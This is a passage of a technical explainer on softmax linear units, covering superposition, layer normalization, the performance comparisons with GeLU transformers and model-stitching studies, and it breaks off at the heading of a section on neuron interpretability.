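# Softmax linear units and the features that layer normalization lets back in

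## Neurons, features and layer normalization in a transformer

The softmax linear unit (SoLU) is an activation function for transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. Elhage, Hume and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced it in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022) to make these models' inner workings easier to understand. SoLU makes the neurons in a layer compete, so that more of them respond to one thing a person can name. On its own, it made the models worse at predicting text. An extra layer normalization fixed this but may let back in some of what SoLU had suppressed.

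The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer a trained network into computations that a person can follow.

### Inside an MLP layer

A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position predicts the next token. For each position it keeps a vector called the residual stream. The vector's starting value comes from a lookup table, and each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it back in. Attention layers move information between positions. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately, using the same weights for all of them.

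Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* gives the sizes for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. Its residual vector has 768 numbers. The MLP layer first applies a linear map, W_in, that turns these into 3,072 numbers, the pre-activations. An activation function then transforms the pre-activations, and another linear map, W_out, brings the result back down to 768 numbers, which the layer adds to the residual stream. Leaving out the constant bias terms and, for the moment, normalization:

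a = W_in · r

h = GeLU(a)

r_new = r + W_out · h

GeLU, the activation function in many transformers of that period, is approximately x · sigmoid(1.7x). The sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so GeLU passes large positive values and blocks large negative ones. A pre-activation of 4 comes out almost unchanged, while −1 comes out as about −0.15. GeLU acts elementwise, so each output depends only on the pre-activation in the same position. Without a nonlinear step between them, W_in and W_out would amount to a single linear map.

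A neuron is one coordinate of the vector h. It has 768 input weights, which determine the pattern in the residual stream that excites it, and 768 output weights, which determine what it adds back when it fires. The output of the layer is the sum of 3,072 contributions, one from each neuron. If each neuron had one clear meaning, a researcher could describe the layer one neuron at a time.

Researchers hope to find features inside the network. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as that the text is Python code or that a number is a count of people. This definition is loose. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered defining a feature as any function of the input, but that includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". They also considered any property that humans understand, but that excludes whatever a network discovers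 before we do. They settled tentatively on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular.

Interpretability researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in activation space. When several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each scaled by its feature's strength. A feature is neuron-aligned if its direction lies along or close to one neuron's axis, and distributed if its direction spans many neurons.

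Nothing so far explains why features should line up with neurons. In the residual stream, there is no particular reason for features to line up with the coordinates, because layers read from it and write to it through linear maps. One could rotate the whole space, rotate the adjoining weight matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically but has different coordinates.

An elementwise activation function makes the choice of axes matter. ReLU, a simpler relative of GeLU, sets negative numbers to zero, so it turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, and the rotation changed the coordinates. Researchers say that such a layer has a privileged basis, and they reserve the word "neuron" for the axes of a privileged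 basis. A privileged basis makes it plausible, but does not guarantee, that features align with neurons.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Features often do not align with neurons. "Softmax Linear Units", by Elhage and colleagues, gives the example of a neuron in a vision model that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic, and one that responds to a single thing is called monosemantic. Polysemanticity is an observation, made by collecting the inputs on which a neuron fires and finding that they have nothing evident in common. Paws and car fronts might share some deep link that people have missed. Elhage and colleagues could not rule this out, but they thought it the less simple explanation.

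According to the superposition hypothesis, neurons are polysemantic because the network represents more features than the layer has neurons, by giving the features overlapping directions. If so, most features cannot have a neuron to themselves, and polysemantic neurons are unavoidable.

Superposition implies polysemantic neurons, but polysemantic neurons are only weak evidence of superposition, because they can also arise without it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, gives a simple example. If two features lie along the axes of two neurons and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features and is therefore polysemantic. The two directions are still at right angles, no information is lost, and rotating them back restores one feature per neuron. No rotation can do this in superposition, because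 there are more features than axes. The survey also describes work by Lecomte and colleagues on models that have more than enough neurons for their features. In these models, random initialization can place several features on the same neuron, and training leaves them there.

How can a layer hold more features than it has dimensions? The smallest case that Shi and colleagues work through has two features and one dimension. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and the network stores only the difference:

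h = f₁ − f₂

ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) recovers the second. If only the first is present, h is 1 and the readings are 1 and 0, which is correct. If only the second is present, h is −1 and the readings are 0 and 1, which is also correct. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel, h is 0, and both readings are 0, as if neither feature were present.

How much this matters depends on how rare the features are. If each occurs independently on 1% of inputs, exactly one is present about 2% of the time, and the code handles all of those cases. Both are present 0.01% of the time. Storing the first feature perfectly and discarding the second would give an expected squared error of 0.01, while the shared code gives 0.0002, fifty times less. The nonlinearity is essential because a purely linear readout of h leaves at least half the variance of each feature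 unexplained, however rare the features are.

Interference is the disturbance that one feature causes in the reading of another. For example, three features can lie in a plane with their directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, at strength 1, projecting the activation vector onto the three directions gives readings of 1, −½ and −½. The two negative readings are interference, which a ReLU removes. If two features are active at strength 1, each reads as ½, half its actual strength. If all three are equally active, their vectors sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this state from one in which no feature is active.

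Working such codes out on paper does not show that training would find them. Elhage and colleagues tested this in their toy models. They generated artificial inputs in which each feature is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A small network had to compress the features into fewer dimensions and reconstruct them through a ReLU, with errors on the more important features costing more. With five features and two dimensions, the outcome depended on sparsity:

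| How often each feature is zero | What the trained network does |
|---|---|
| Never | Gives the two most important features a dimension each and drops the other three |
| 80% of the time | Stores four features as two opposed pairs and drops the fifth |
| 90% of the time | Stores all five, with directions arranged as a pentagon |

In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap positively, by about 0.31. A ReLU alone cannot remove positive interference, so the network also learns a slightly negative bias that subtracts it. Training balances the gain from representing one more feature against the interference that feature adds, which does less harm when features are sparse. The trade-off improves in higher dimensions, because the number of almost perpendicular directions that fit in an n-dimensional space grows exponentially with n.

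These networks only store features and recover them, whereas an MLP layer also has to compute. "Toy Models of Superposition" also describes an experiment that trained 40 ReLU neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. Without superposition, each feature needs two neurons, one for each sign, so 40 neurons could serve only 20 features. When features were always present, each neuron served a single feature. A few slightly polysemantic neurons appeared once features were present about 10% of the time, and at 0.1% every neuron was highly polysemantic. Gradient descent can therefore produce superposition in small networks trained on synthetic data. The paper calls it very unclear what carries over to real networks, and researchers still dispute whether the MLP neurons of language models are in superposition at all.

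### Layer normalization

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, proposed the operation to stabilize and speed up training. It takes a vector x with d coordinates and computes the mean and the variance of those coordinates:

μ = (1/d) · Σ xᵢ

σ² = (1/d) · Σ (xᵢ − μ)²

It then rescales each coordinate:

LN(x)ᵢ = γᵢ · (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + βᵢ

Here σ is the standard deviation. The learned scale γᵢ and shift βᵢ let the network set a size and offset for each coordinate. The small constant ε prevents division by a number close to zero. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives 10⁻⁶ as a typical value. The 2016 formula did not include ε.

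Layer normalization turns the vector (3, 1, 1, −1), which has mean 1 and variance 2, into about (1.41, 0, 0, −1.41) before the learned scale and shift. A vector one tenth the size, (0.3, 0.1, 0.1, −0.1), gives practically the same output, because its standard deviation is also one tenth the size. Ba and colleagues list among the method's properties that multiplying a single input by a positive constant leaves the result unchanged. With ε in the formula, this invariance is only approximate, and it fails for very small vectors. Dividing the original vector by 1,000 reduces its variance to 0.000002, which is comparable to ε, so the first coordinate of the output is about 1.15 instead of 1.41.

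Unlike GeLU, layer normalization is not elementwise. Every coordinate of the output depends on all the others through the mean and the standard deviation.

A transformer such as GPT-2 applies layer normalization to the vector read from the residual stream before each attention layer, each MLP layer, and the final map that produces predictions. An ordinary MLP layer has no layer normalization between its activation function and W_out, but the SoLU models add one there.

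### Avoiding superposition or decoding it

Anthropic's researchers had reason to care about MLP neurons in 2022 because their earlier work had left out MLP layers. Six months before SoLU, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) had reverse engineered only small transformers built from attention layers, because they had had "much less success" in understanding MLP layers. MLP layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. In GPT-2 Small, the two maps of one MLP layer contain about 4.7 million weights, against 2.4 million in the attention layer beside it. Many attention heads also interact with MLP layers, so less than the remaining third of the model could be understood without them.

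MLP layers were hard to understand partly for a mathematical reason. In a network with only attention layers, researchers could multiply weight matrices together to describe the path from input tokens to output tokens without interpreting the activations in between. The nonlinearity in an MLP layer prevents this, so researchers have to work out what the activations mean. The obvious approach was to interpret individual neurons, but polysemanticity made this difficult. The SoLU paper calls the failure to understand MLP layers a major blocker and reports very little progress on the first MLP layer of any model, despite significant effort.

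If superposition is the cause, one can try to train models that have less of it, or take an ordinary model and decode its features afterwards. The toy-model paper by Elhage and colleagues describes the drawbacks of both. In a toy model, penalizing the total size of the hidden activations is enough to avoid superposition, but it raises the loss. In a language model the increase could be large. Such models store facts about people so obscure that their names turn up far less than once in a million tokens, and superposition may be what lets a limited number of neurons hold so many rare facts. The paper also suggests a possible way around this. A model is limited by the amount of arithmetic it performs, and the number of neurons matters only because the usual designs tie the two together. A mixture-of-experts model runs only some blocks of its neurons on any given input, so it can have more neurons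 for the same amount of arithmetic and might be able to dedicate more of them to single features.

Decoding does not change the model or its performance. It involves finding more feature directions than there are neurons, such that each activation vector is a combination of only a few of them. Nobody knows in advance how many directions to look for. The authors imagined a data matrix of millions of neurons by billions of tokens, and a factorization perhaps a thousand times larger than the layer. The model's superposition is already fixed, so training can't be used to make decoding easier. They also allowed for a hybrid approach that changes the model to reduce superposition enough to make decoding easier.

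SoLU is an attempt to avoid superposition. Its designers expected that preventing superposition during training would be easier than dealing with it afterwards, and they looked for a change small enough for a competitive model to adopt. They kept the rest of the architecture and replaced the sigmoid in GeLU with a softmax over the layer's neurons, so each neuron's output depends on the pre-activations of all the neurons in the layer.

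## The softmax linear unit and how it makes neurons compete

GeLU multiplies each pre-activation by a sigmoid of that same pre-activation. One way to write the sigmoid is

sigmoid(z) = exp(z) / (exp(z) + 1)

The 1 in the denominator is exp(0), so the sigmoid weighs a neuron against a fixed rival whose value is always zero. The softmax makes the same kind of comparison among many numbers. It exponentiates each one and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1:

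softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

Elhage and colleagues put the softmax where GeLU has the sigmoid:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · softmax(x)ᵢ

The softmax sums over all the neurons of one MLP layer at one token position. SoLU drops GeLU's factor of 1.7, but this does not restrict the network, which can scale W_in up by 1.7 and W_out down by the same factor.

A little algebra brings SoLU back to a form that resembles GeLU:

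SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · sigmoid(xᵢ − tᵢ), where tᵢ = ln Σ exp(xⱼ) over all j ≠ i

The sigmoid acts as a gate that is half open at a pre-activation of 0 in GeLU and at tᵢ in SoLU. The threshold tᵢ rises whenever the pre-activation of any other neuron rises.

Elhage and colleagues illustrate the effect with layers of four neurons, rounding most of the results to whole numbers. With more decimal places, and with GeLU for comparison, their examples come out as follows:

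| Pre-activations | After GeLU | After SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (4.00, 0.85, 4.00, 0.85) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4.00, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |

For the input (4, 1, 4, 1), GeLU makes the strong neurons about 5 times as active as the weak ones, and SoLU makes them 80 times as active. In SoLU, the two strong neurons also split the softmax weight, so each outputs about half its input value.

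The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length, so each is a rotated version of the other. SoLU shrinks (2, 2, 2, 2) from length 4 to length 1, but only shrinks (4, 0, 0, 0) to length 3.79. This dependence on direction gives the layer a privileged basis, even though SoLU isn't elementwise.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the softmax as shrinking small neuron outputs and amplifying large ones. The amplification is only relative, because no softmax weight exceeds 1 and so no output is larger in magnitude than its pre-activation.

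### Suppression as a derivative

Write sᵢ for the softmax weight of neuron i and yᵢ = xᵢ · sᵢ for its output. The effect of another neuron's pre-activation on that output is

∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ = −yᵢ · sⱼ (for j ≠ i)

This derivative is zero with GeLU, but with SoLU it is negative whenever yᵢ is positive, so exciting neuron j lowers the output of neuron i. The effect is stronger the more softmax weight neuron j already has. In the layer (4, 1, 4, 1), raising the third pre-activation by 0.1 lowers the first neuron's output by about 0.09, while raising the second by the same amount lowers that output by less than 0.005.

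Dividing both sides by yᵢ leaves −sⱼ, which does not depend on i. When neuron j's input rises, all the other outputs therefore shrink by the same fraction, and the ratios among them do not change. This is why a layer normalization placed after SoLU can undo so much of the suppression.

The competition makes the network harder to interpret. A neuron's output in a SoLU layer depends on how strongly the rest of the layer is excited as well as on the neuron's own input weights, whereas in a GeLU layer the input weights are enough to determine it.

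### Why competition might give a feature its own neuron

Elhage and colleagues listed architectural properties that might reduce polysemanticity. Of these, SoLU has lateral inhibition and, at least approximately, sparsity and superlinear growth.

A superlinear function grows more than in proportion to its input. ReLU is not superlinear for positive numbers, because it leaves them unchanged. The vectors (4, 0) and (2.83, 2.83) have the same length before and after ReLU, so spreading a feature over two neurons does not weaken it. Squaring the coordinates instead gives (16, 0), with length 16, and (8, 8), with length 11.3, so the feature has a larger effect if it lies on one neuron. Because a superlinear function boosts large values disproportionately, and does so one neuron at a time, a network may do better by learning features that lie along single neurons. Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues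 (2023) give essentially this reason for expecting superlinear functions to align features with neurons in *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*.

SoLU shrinks a distributed feature by an amount that depends on how active the other neurons are. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to lateral inhibition in neuroscience, where an excited nerve cell dampens its neighbours. Suppose a feature puts a pre-activation of 1 on each of four neurons, and a fifth neuron serves some other feature. While the fifth is at 0, each of the four outputs is 0.23. When the fifth rises to 4, they drop to 0.04. Larger weights in W_out could make up for a constant shrinkage, but no fixed set of weights can correct for both cases. The fifth neuron's output falls proportionally much less, from 3.73 without the distributed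 feature to 3.34 with it. A feature on one strongly active neuron is therefore a more dependable signal for later layers than a feature spread over several weakly active ones.

Sparsity here means that few neurons are strongly active at once. SoLU enforces a version of it by limiting the sum of the layer's outputs, which is a weighted average of the pre-activations and so can never exceed the largest one. Under GeLU, a thousand neurons can all have an output of 4, but under SoLU, a thousand neurons with equal pre-activations of 4 would have outputs of at most 0.004 each. This limit favors representing each feature with one neuron over spreading it across many strongly active neurons.

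These arguments concern which solutions the activation function favours, but they do not show that training finds such solutions, or that the gain outweighs the benefit of packing more features into the layer.

### The same formula with 2,048 neurons

Real MLP layers have far more than four neurons. Nanda trained and released a set of small SoLU language models whose residual vectors have 512 numbers. An MLP layer is usually four times as wide as the residual vector, which gives 2,048 neurons. Elhage and colleagues give no worked example at this width, so the figures below are a new calculation from the formula, not measurements from a trained model. In each row, one neuron has the pre-activation in the left-hand column and all the others are at zero.

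| Pre-activation | GeLU | SoLU, 4 neurons | SoLU, 2,048 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.94 | 1.42 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 3.79 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 6.00 | 5.96 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 8.00 | 7.99 | 4.74 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 9.15 |

In the wide layer, a pre-activation of 4 becomes only 0.10, because the neuron contributes exp(4) ≈ 54.6 to the softmax denominator while the 2,047 neurons at zero contribute 1 each. A neuron needs a pre-activation of ln 2,047 ≈ 7.6 to take half of the softmax weight. The four-neuron examples therefore make the unit look better than it is, since the feature they show as preserved would lose 97% of its size in a layer of realistic width.

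The table also shows where a neuron's output grows superlinearly. Raising the pre-activation from 4 to 8 multiplies the output by about 46. But once a neuron holds nearly all the weight, its output follows its pre-activation, as it would with GeLU.

The threshold depends on the rest of the layer. If the other neurons are at −2 instead of zero, it falls to 5.6, and a pre-activation of 4 comes out as 0.66. If they are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, it rises to about 8.1, because the exponential gives more weight to values above zero than to those below. Training can change W_in and its biases to lower the background or raise the peaks. The calculation therefore implies that the network has to learn a much larger gap between an active neuron and the others than the small examples suggest, not that a trained SoLU layer barely responds to its input. The threshold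 grows only logarithmically with width, so making the layer ten times as wide raises it by 2.3.

For pre-activations above the threshold, a wide layer favours concentration more strongly than a narrow one. A feature of length 8 placed on one neuron out of 2,048 produces an output of length 4.74. Spreading the same feature evenly over four of those neurons, with 4 on each, produces an output of length 0.19, about 25 times smaller. In a layer of only four neurons, the ratio is 4.

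A harder problem, which no choice of width or background removes, is that SoLU also suppresses features that have their own neurons when several are active at once, as often happens. If ten of the 2,048 neurons are at 8, each outputs 0.75, compared with 4.74 for one neuron alone. Those ten pre-activations can come from ten separate features or from one feature spread over ten neurons, and SoLU suppresses both alike. Its designers wanted to discourage spreading a feature over many neurons, but SoLU penalizes simultaneous activity, which is only a proxy for that.

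### Negative pre-activations and hard selection

GeLU turns a pre-activation of −4 into −0.004. SoLU's output also depends on the other neurons. If 2,047 others are at zero, SoLU turns −4 into −0.00004. But the softmax depends only on the differences between pre-activations, and its weights add up to 1 even when every pre-activation is negative. So SoLU turns (−4, −4, −4, −4) into (−1, −1, −1, −1), and (−1, −4, −4, −4) into about (−0.87, −0.17, −0.17, −0.17). In the last case, the least negative neuron has the most negative output because it gets most of the softmax weight.

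In a layer of thousands of neurons this should be rare. If any neuron is at zero or above, no output in the layer can fall below about −0.28. When yᵢ is negative, the derivative −yᵢ · sⱼ is positive, so competition still moves the output towards zero.

A cruder way to make neurons compete is top-k selection, which keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, it turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into (4, 0, 4, 0). The two largest values are unchanged, whereas SoLU roughly halves them. Top-k also fixes the number of active neurons in advance, while SoLU may give one neuron nearly all the weight on one token and spread it over fifty on the next.

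SoLU gives every neuron a nonzero output, however small, unless its pre-activation is exactly zero. This keeps the function smooth, so some gradient reaches even the losing neurons during training. It also preserves the information those neurons carried, at a reduced scale.

### Competition within groups

The largest models need a modified version. Elhage and colleagues trained them with tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's weight matrices across several processors, so no processor holds the activations of the whole MLP layer. A softmax over all the neurons would require the processors to exchange information in every MLP layer. To avoid this, the researchers applied the softmax and the extra layer normalization separately to the neurons on each processor. In these "blocked" models, a neuron competes only with the others on its processor.

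Blocking lowers the threshold somewhat. A 64-layer transformer of standard proportions with 50 billion parameters, the size of the largest SoLU model, would have roughly 32,000 neurons in each MLP layer. If all the others had pre-activations of zero, a neuron would need a pre-activation of 10.4 to take half the weight. If we assume that eight processors share the layer, 8.3 would be enough.

Blocking also weakens the competition, because neurons in different groups don't suppress one another. Suppose again that a layer has 2,048 neurons, four with an input of 8 and the rest at zero. If all the neurons are in one group, each of the four has an output of 1.7. If the layer is split into eight groups of 256 and the four neurons are in different groups, each has an output of 7.4. A feature spread over one neuron per group would therefore avoid most of the suppression. Elhage and colleagues report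 that blocking had no substantial effect on performance or interpretability, but they describe these experiments as informal.

### SoLU in toy models of superposition

A natural check on the design is to put SoLU into the small networks that first demonstrated superposition. Lad and Kostolansky (2023), in *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models*, did this with six activation functions. They kept the compression task and varied the output function f:

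h = W · x

x′ = f(Wᵀ · h + b)

In the main experiment, x has ten features, again with values between 0 and 1, and h has five dimensions.

With ReLU as f, the results matched the earlier ones. With GeLU and its close relative SiLU, each hidden dimension generally held at most two features, with one dominant. Tanh produced almost no superposition. With SoLU, every feature was in superposition to some degree at every level of sparsity, including when all features were always present.

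In another experiment, with 200 features and 20 dimensions, SoLU and the sigmoid packed in the most features, nearly 20 per dimension when features were rare. That number can't be a plain count, since 200 features in 20 dimensions is only 10 per dimension. The measure probably sums squared weights, as the original toy-model work did, so large weights raise it.

SoLU would need large weights on this task. If all ten features are present with an average value of 0.5, the outputs should add up to 5. The sum of SoLU's outputs cannot exceed the largest pre-activation, so at least one pre-activation has to reach 5, even though the values to be reproduced are no greater than 1. Lad and Kostolansky conclude that a winner-takes-all function is not suited to reconstructing independent values.

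A more basic reason not to count the result against SoLU is that these networks apply f to the output, whose coordinates already correspond to features one for one. The hidden vector h, where the superposition occurs, has no activation function, so its dimensions do not compete. The experiment shows that SoLU at the output does not prevent superposition in a linear layer before it, but the designers' claim concerned neurons that themselves pass through SoLU.

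Work on image models comes closer to that claim. *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (2025) examined superlinear activation functions in vision networks with fewer than 1.5 million parameters, and its results suggest that limiting interference between features can improve accuracy at that size. In the language models of Elhage and colleagues, however, SoLU alone made predictions worse.

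## What matched performance means and how it was reached

Elhage and colleagues first replaced GeLU with SoLU without changing anything else in the model. The neurons seemed much easier to interpret, but the models predicted text only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. The loss in performance was greater for larger SoLU models.

"Softmax Linear Units" points out that an interpretable model is easy to make if it can perform badly, since one could replace any network with a linear regression. Without the added layer normalization, models with softmax linear units performed worse, and making up for the loss with size alone would have taken roughly 1.4 to 2 times as many parameters. Companies were unlikely to accept this, since the largest language models of 2022 already cost millions of dollars to train.

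An extra layer normalization between SoLU and W_out removed the penalty. In the earlier notation for an MLP layer, the hidden vector became

h = LN(SoLU(a))

The researchers added layer normalization after SoLU because they thought it might correct the scale of the activations, which SoLU shrinks, and make training easier. They still took SoLU(a), the vector before this normalization, as the neurons to interpret. They later suspected that the normalization also lets back in features that SoLU had suppressed.

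### The same normalization in ordinary transformers

Eight months before the SoLU paper, *NormFormer* (Shleifer, Weston and Ott, 2021) had already put a layer normalization at the same point in GeLU transformers. The purpose was to address a problem with gradients, which determine how much each weight changes in a training step, rather than to improve interpretability. In transformers that normalize the input to each layer, as GPT-2 does, early layers receive much larger gradients than late ones.

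NormFormer adds three operations to each transformer block: a learned scale for every attention head, a layer normalization after the attention layer, and another after the activation function of the MLP layer. In the trained models, this last normalization had smaller learned scales in early layers. Smaller inputs to W_out mean smaller gradients for its weights, so the gradients in early and late layers became closer in size.

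Shleifer and colleagues trained models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters and gave each NormFormer model the same GPU time as its baseline. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, for which lower is better. At 1.3 billion parameters, the baseline had a perplexity of 12.21 and NormFormer had 11.94.

They also removed the operations one at a time from a model with 125 million parameters. The complete version, which also included a learned scale on the residual stream, reached a perplexity of 15.88, compared with 16.37 for the baseline. Without the normalization after the activation function, it reached 16.14, losing about half of the gain. A simpler normalization that doesn't subtract the mean worked equally well. A gated activation function, which scales the neurons without normalizing them, did worse. Dividing by the overall size of the vector therefore seems to be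 what helps.

Layer normalization may help a model train without being necessary afterward. *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that fine-tuning can remove every layer normalization from every GPT-2 model, raising the largest model's loss by only 0.03. But GPT-2 has no normalization after its activation functions, so the result doesn't show whether a trained SoLU model could do without its extra one.

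### Converting a loss into a model size

A language model's loss, measured in nats, is the average of −ln p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The models in the SoLU comparison had losses between 1.6 and 3 nats, which correspond to typical (geometric mean) probabilities of about 20% and 5% for the correct token. A difference of 0.01 nats changes that probability by about 1% of its value, for example from 20% to 20.2%.

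A difference in loss is hard to interpret by itself, so Elhage and colleagues translated it into model size. The loss of language models falls smoothly as they grow, along a curve called a scaling law. The researchers used this curve to find the size at which the baseline would reach the same loss as a SoLU model, then divided that size by the SoLU model's own size.

"Softmax Linear Units" illustrates this measure with made-up figures. Suppose a baseline with 1 billion parameters has a loss of 2.3, and one with 2 billion has a loss of 2.1. A SoLU model with 1 billion parameters and a loss of 2.1 then matches a baseline twice its size, so it scores 2×. If its loss were 2.2 instead, interpolating between the two baselines would give about 1.4×. On the same scale, SoLU without the extra normalization had scored between 0.5× and 0.7×.

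### Results from 1 to 64 layers

Elhage and colleagues trained pairs of models, one with GeLU and one with SoLU followed by layer normalization. Both models in a pair had the same hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that researchers choose before training. The GeLU baseline resembled GPT-3 and Gopher, large language models from 2020 and 2021. The smallest models had one layer and about 10 million parameters, the largest had 64 layers and about 50 billion, and each size was roughly four times the one before.

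Adding layer normalization removed the penalty that had grown with model size. The SoLU models now always scored between 0.95× and 1.05×, which in most cases meant a difference of no more than 0.01 nats. The 50-billion-parameter model scored 1.01×. SoLU may do slightly better relative to the baseline as models grow, but the researchers thought this apparent trend was more likely noise.

An average over all tokens can conceal a weakness in one area, so they also ran seven standard tests:

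- Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage
- HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation
- ARC and OpenBookQA, which consist of school science questions
- MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects
- TriviaQA, which tests factual recall
- arithmetic

SoLU and baseline models scored similarly on most tests at every size. SoLU seemed better at arithmetic and the baseline at TriviaQA, but neither had a consistent advantage. The TriviaQA result is weak evidence that competition among neurons might leave less room for rare facts, since only one of the seven tests fits that explanation.

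SoLU slowed training by less than 1% with suitable GPU code. The softmax takes little arithmetic compared with the two large matrix multiplications of the MLP layer. Shleifer and colleagues measured a 6% slowdown from the normalizations in NormFormer at 125 million parameters and a 2% slowdown at 2.7 billion. The relative slowdown should shrink as models get wider, because the arithmetic in a softmax or a normalization grows in proportion to the number of neurons, while the arithmetic in the matrix multiplications grows with the square of that number.

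### How close the match is

The extra layer normalization in the SoLU models gave them an advantage over their baselines, since NormFormer had shown that it improves ordinary transformers too. A stricter comparison would give the GeLU baseline the same normalization. Elhage and colleagues trained one such model, with 16 layers, but they used it to compare neurons and did not report its loss.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much this omission affects the comparison. If a 5% change in size corresponds to 0.01 nats, and loss changes linearly with the logarithm of size, then performing like a model 30–50% smaller means losing about 0.07 to 0.14 nats. In the NormFormer experiment, removing the normalization after the activation function raised the perplexity from 15.88 to 16.14, a difference of 0.016 nats. The normalization therefore improved SoLU's loss several times more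 than it improves GeLU's, and its general benefit to training cannot account for most of the recovery. But 0.016 nats is also slightly more than the margin within which SoLU matched its baseline. A SoLU model might still perform only as well as a GeLU model with the same normalization that is about 8% smaller. The 0.016 figure comes from a different architecture and training setup, so this estimate gives only an order of magnitude.

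Elhage and colleagues did not tune the hyperparameters of either model. They argue that this probably understates SoLU's performance, because they kept settings that earlier work had used for the baseline. That is plausible, but the possible effect of tuning is large compared with the differences between the two models. When Shleifer and colleagues raised the learning rate of an ordinary model with 355 million parameters from 0.0003 to 0.001, its perplexity fell from 15.41 to 14.85, a drop in loss of 0.037 nats. Nobody knows how much either the SoLU model or the baseline would have gained from similar tuning.

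The comparison also covers only one family of architectures, trained on one dataset. Compared with GPT-3, these models had a longer context window (8,192 tokens), encoded token positions differently, combined dense and sparse attention within each layer, and were trained on data with a larger share of books. Elhage and colleagues could not rule out that some of these choices contributed to the results.

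The practical finding of 2022 still holds. A model with SoLU and the extra normalization performed about as well as the standard design of the time, while a model with SoLU alone performed far worse.

### Stitching GeLU and SoLU models together

Elhage and colleagues found it striking that two networks could perform "equivalent computations" while one was much easier to interpret. Their measurements support only the weaker claim that the two kinds of model predict about equally well. Models with the same average loss may do well on different tokens, or reach the same prediction by different steps.

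In 2023, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* looked at the intermediate steps with a method called model stitching. The researchers ran a text through the first l layers of one trained model, f, and passed the resulting residual stream to the remaining layers of another, g:

prediction = g_after l( φ( f_up to l(text) ) )

The connector φ is a learned linear map with a constant term, plus a layer normalization. The researchers trained the connector for 2,000 steps and kept both models frozen. The loss stays low if g can continue from the state f produced, with only this simple translation between them.

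They used GeLU and SoLU models that Nanda had trained in two sizes, one with three layers (9.4 million parameters) and one with four (13 million). They used the validation part of the Pile, a large public collection of text, both to fit the connector and to score it. In both sizes and at every layer they tried, feeding SoLU layers into a GeLU model gave a higher loss than feeding GeLU layers into a SoLU model. Tests on finished models do not easily reveal such an asymmetry because they score only the final output. The study's other measure, centered kernel alignment, could not have shown it either, because it measures the statistical similarity of two sets of activations and gives the same value in both directions.

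The researchers conjecture that SoLU reduces the capacity of the hidden layers. If so, the intermediate state of a GeLU model would contain everything a SoLU model uses and more, and a GeLU model given a SoLU state would be missing the extra part. They suggest that this may be analogous to earlier stitching experiments on vision models of different widths.

Part of the penalty could also come from the difficulty of training the connector. To check this, the researchers stitched each model to itself. A perfect connector would leave the residual stream unchanged and add no penalty, so any remaining penalty reflects how hard the connector is to train. The penalty was smaller for SoLU-to-SoLU than for GeLU-to-GeLU, and larger for both mixed combinations than for either of these. Training difficulty alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the mixed models' penalties.

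It could still explain the difference between the two directions. The combinations differ in both which model comes first and which comes last, and the self-stitching results suggest that a connector is easier to train when it has SoLU layers on both sides. If feeding into SoLU layers is what makes training easier, GeLU-to-SoLU would perform better even if both kinds of model carried the same information. The experiment cannot separate this explanation from the capacity explanation.

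The capacity explanation could be right without SoLU models predicting any worse. Their later layers may not need the information missing from the intermediate state, or may compute it themselves. The information that seems missing could also be present in a form that a linear map cannot translate. The connector acts on the residual stream, so the result doesn't show which features or neurons cause the difference.

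The study gives a reason to doubt that GeLU and SoLU models perform the same computation in two forms, one easier to read than the other. If they did, a simple translation between them should work about equally well in both directions, and it did not. But the study used very small models. The largest SoLU model of Elhage and colleagues had nearly 4,000 times as many parameters as the larger pair in this study, and the study's researchers caution that the asymmetry may not persist in larger models.

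## How many neurons became interpretable, and by what measure

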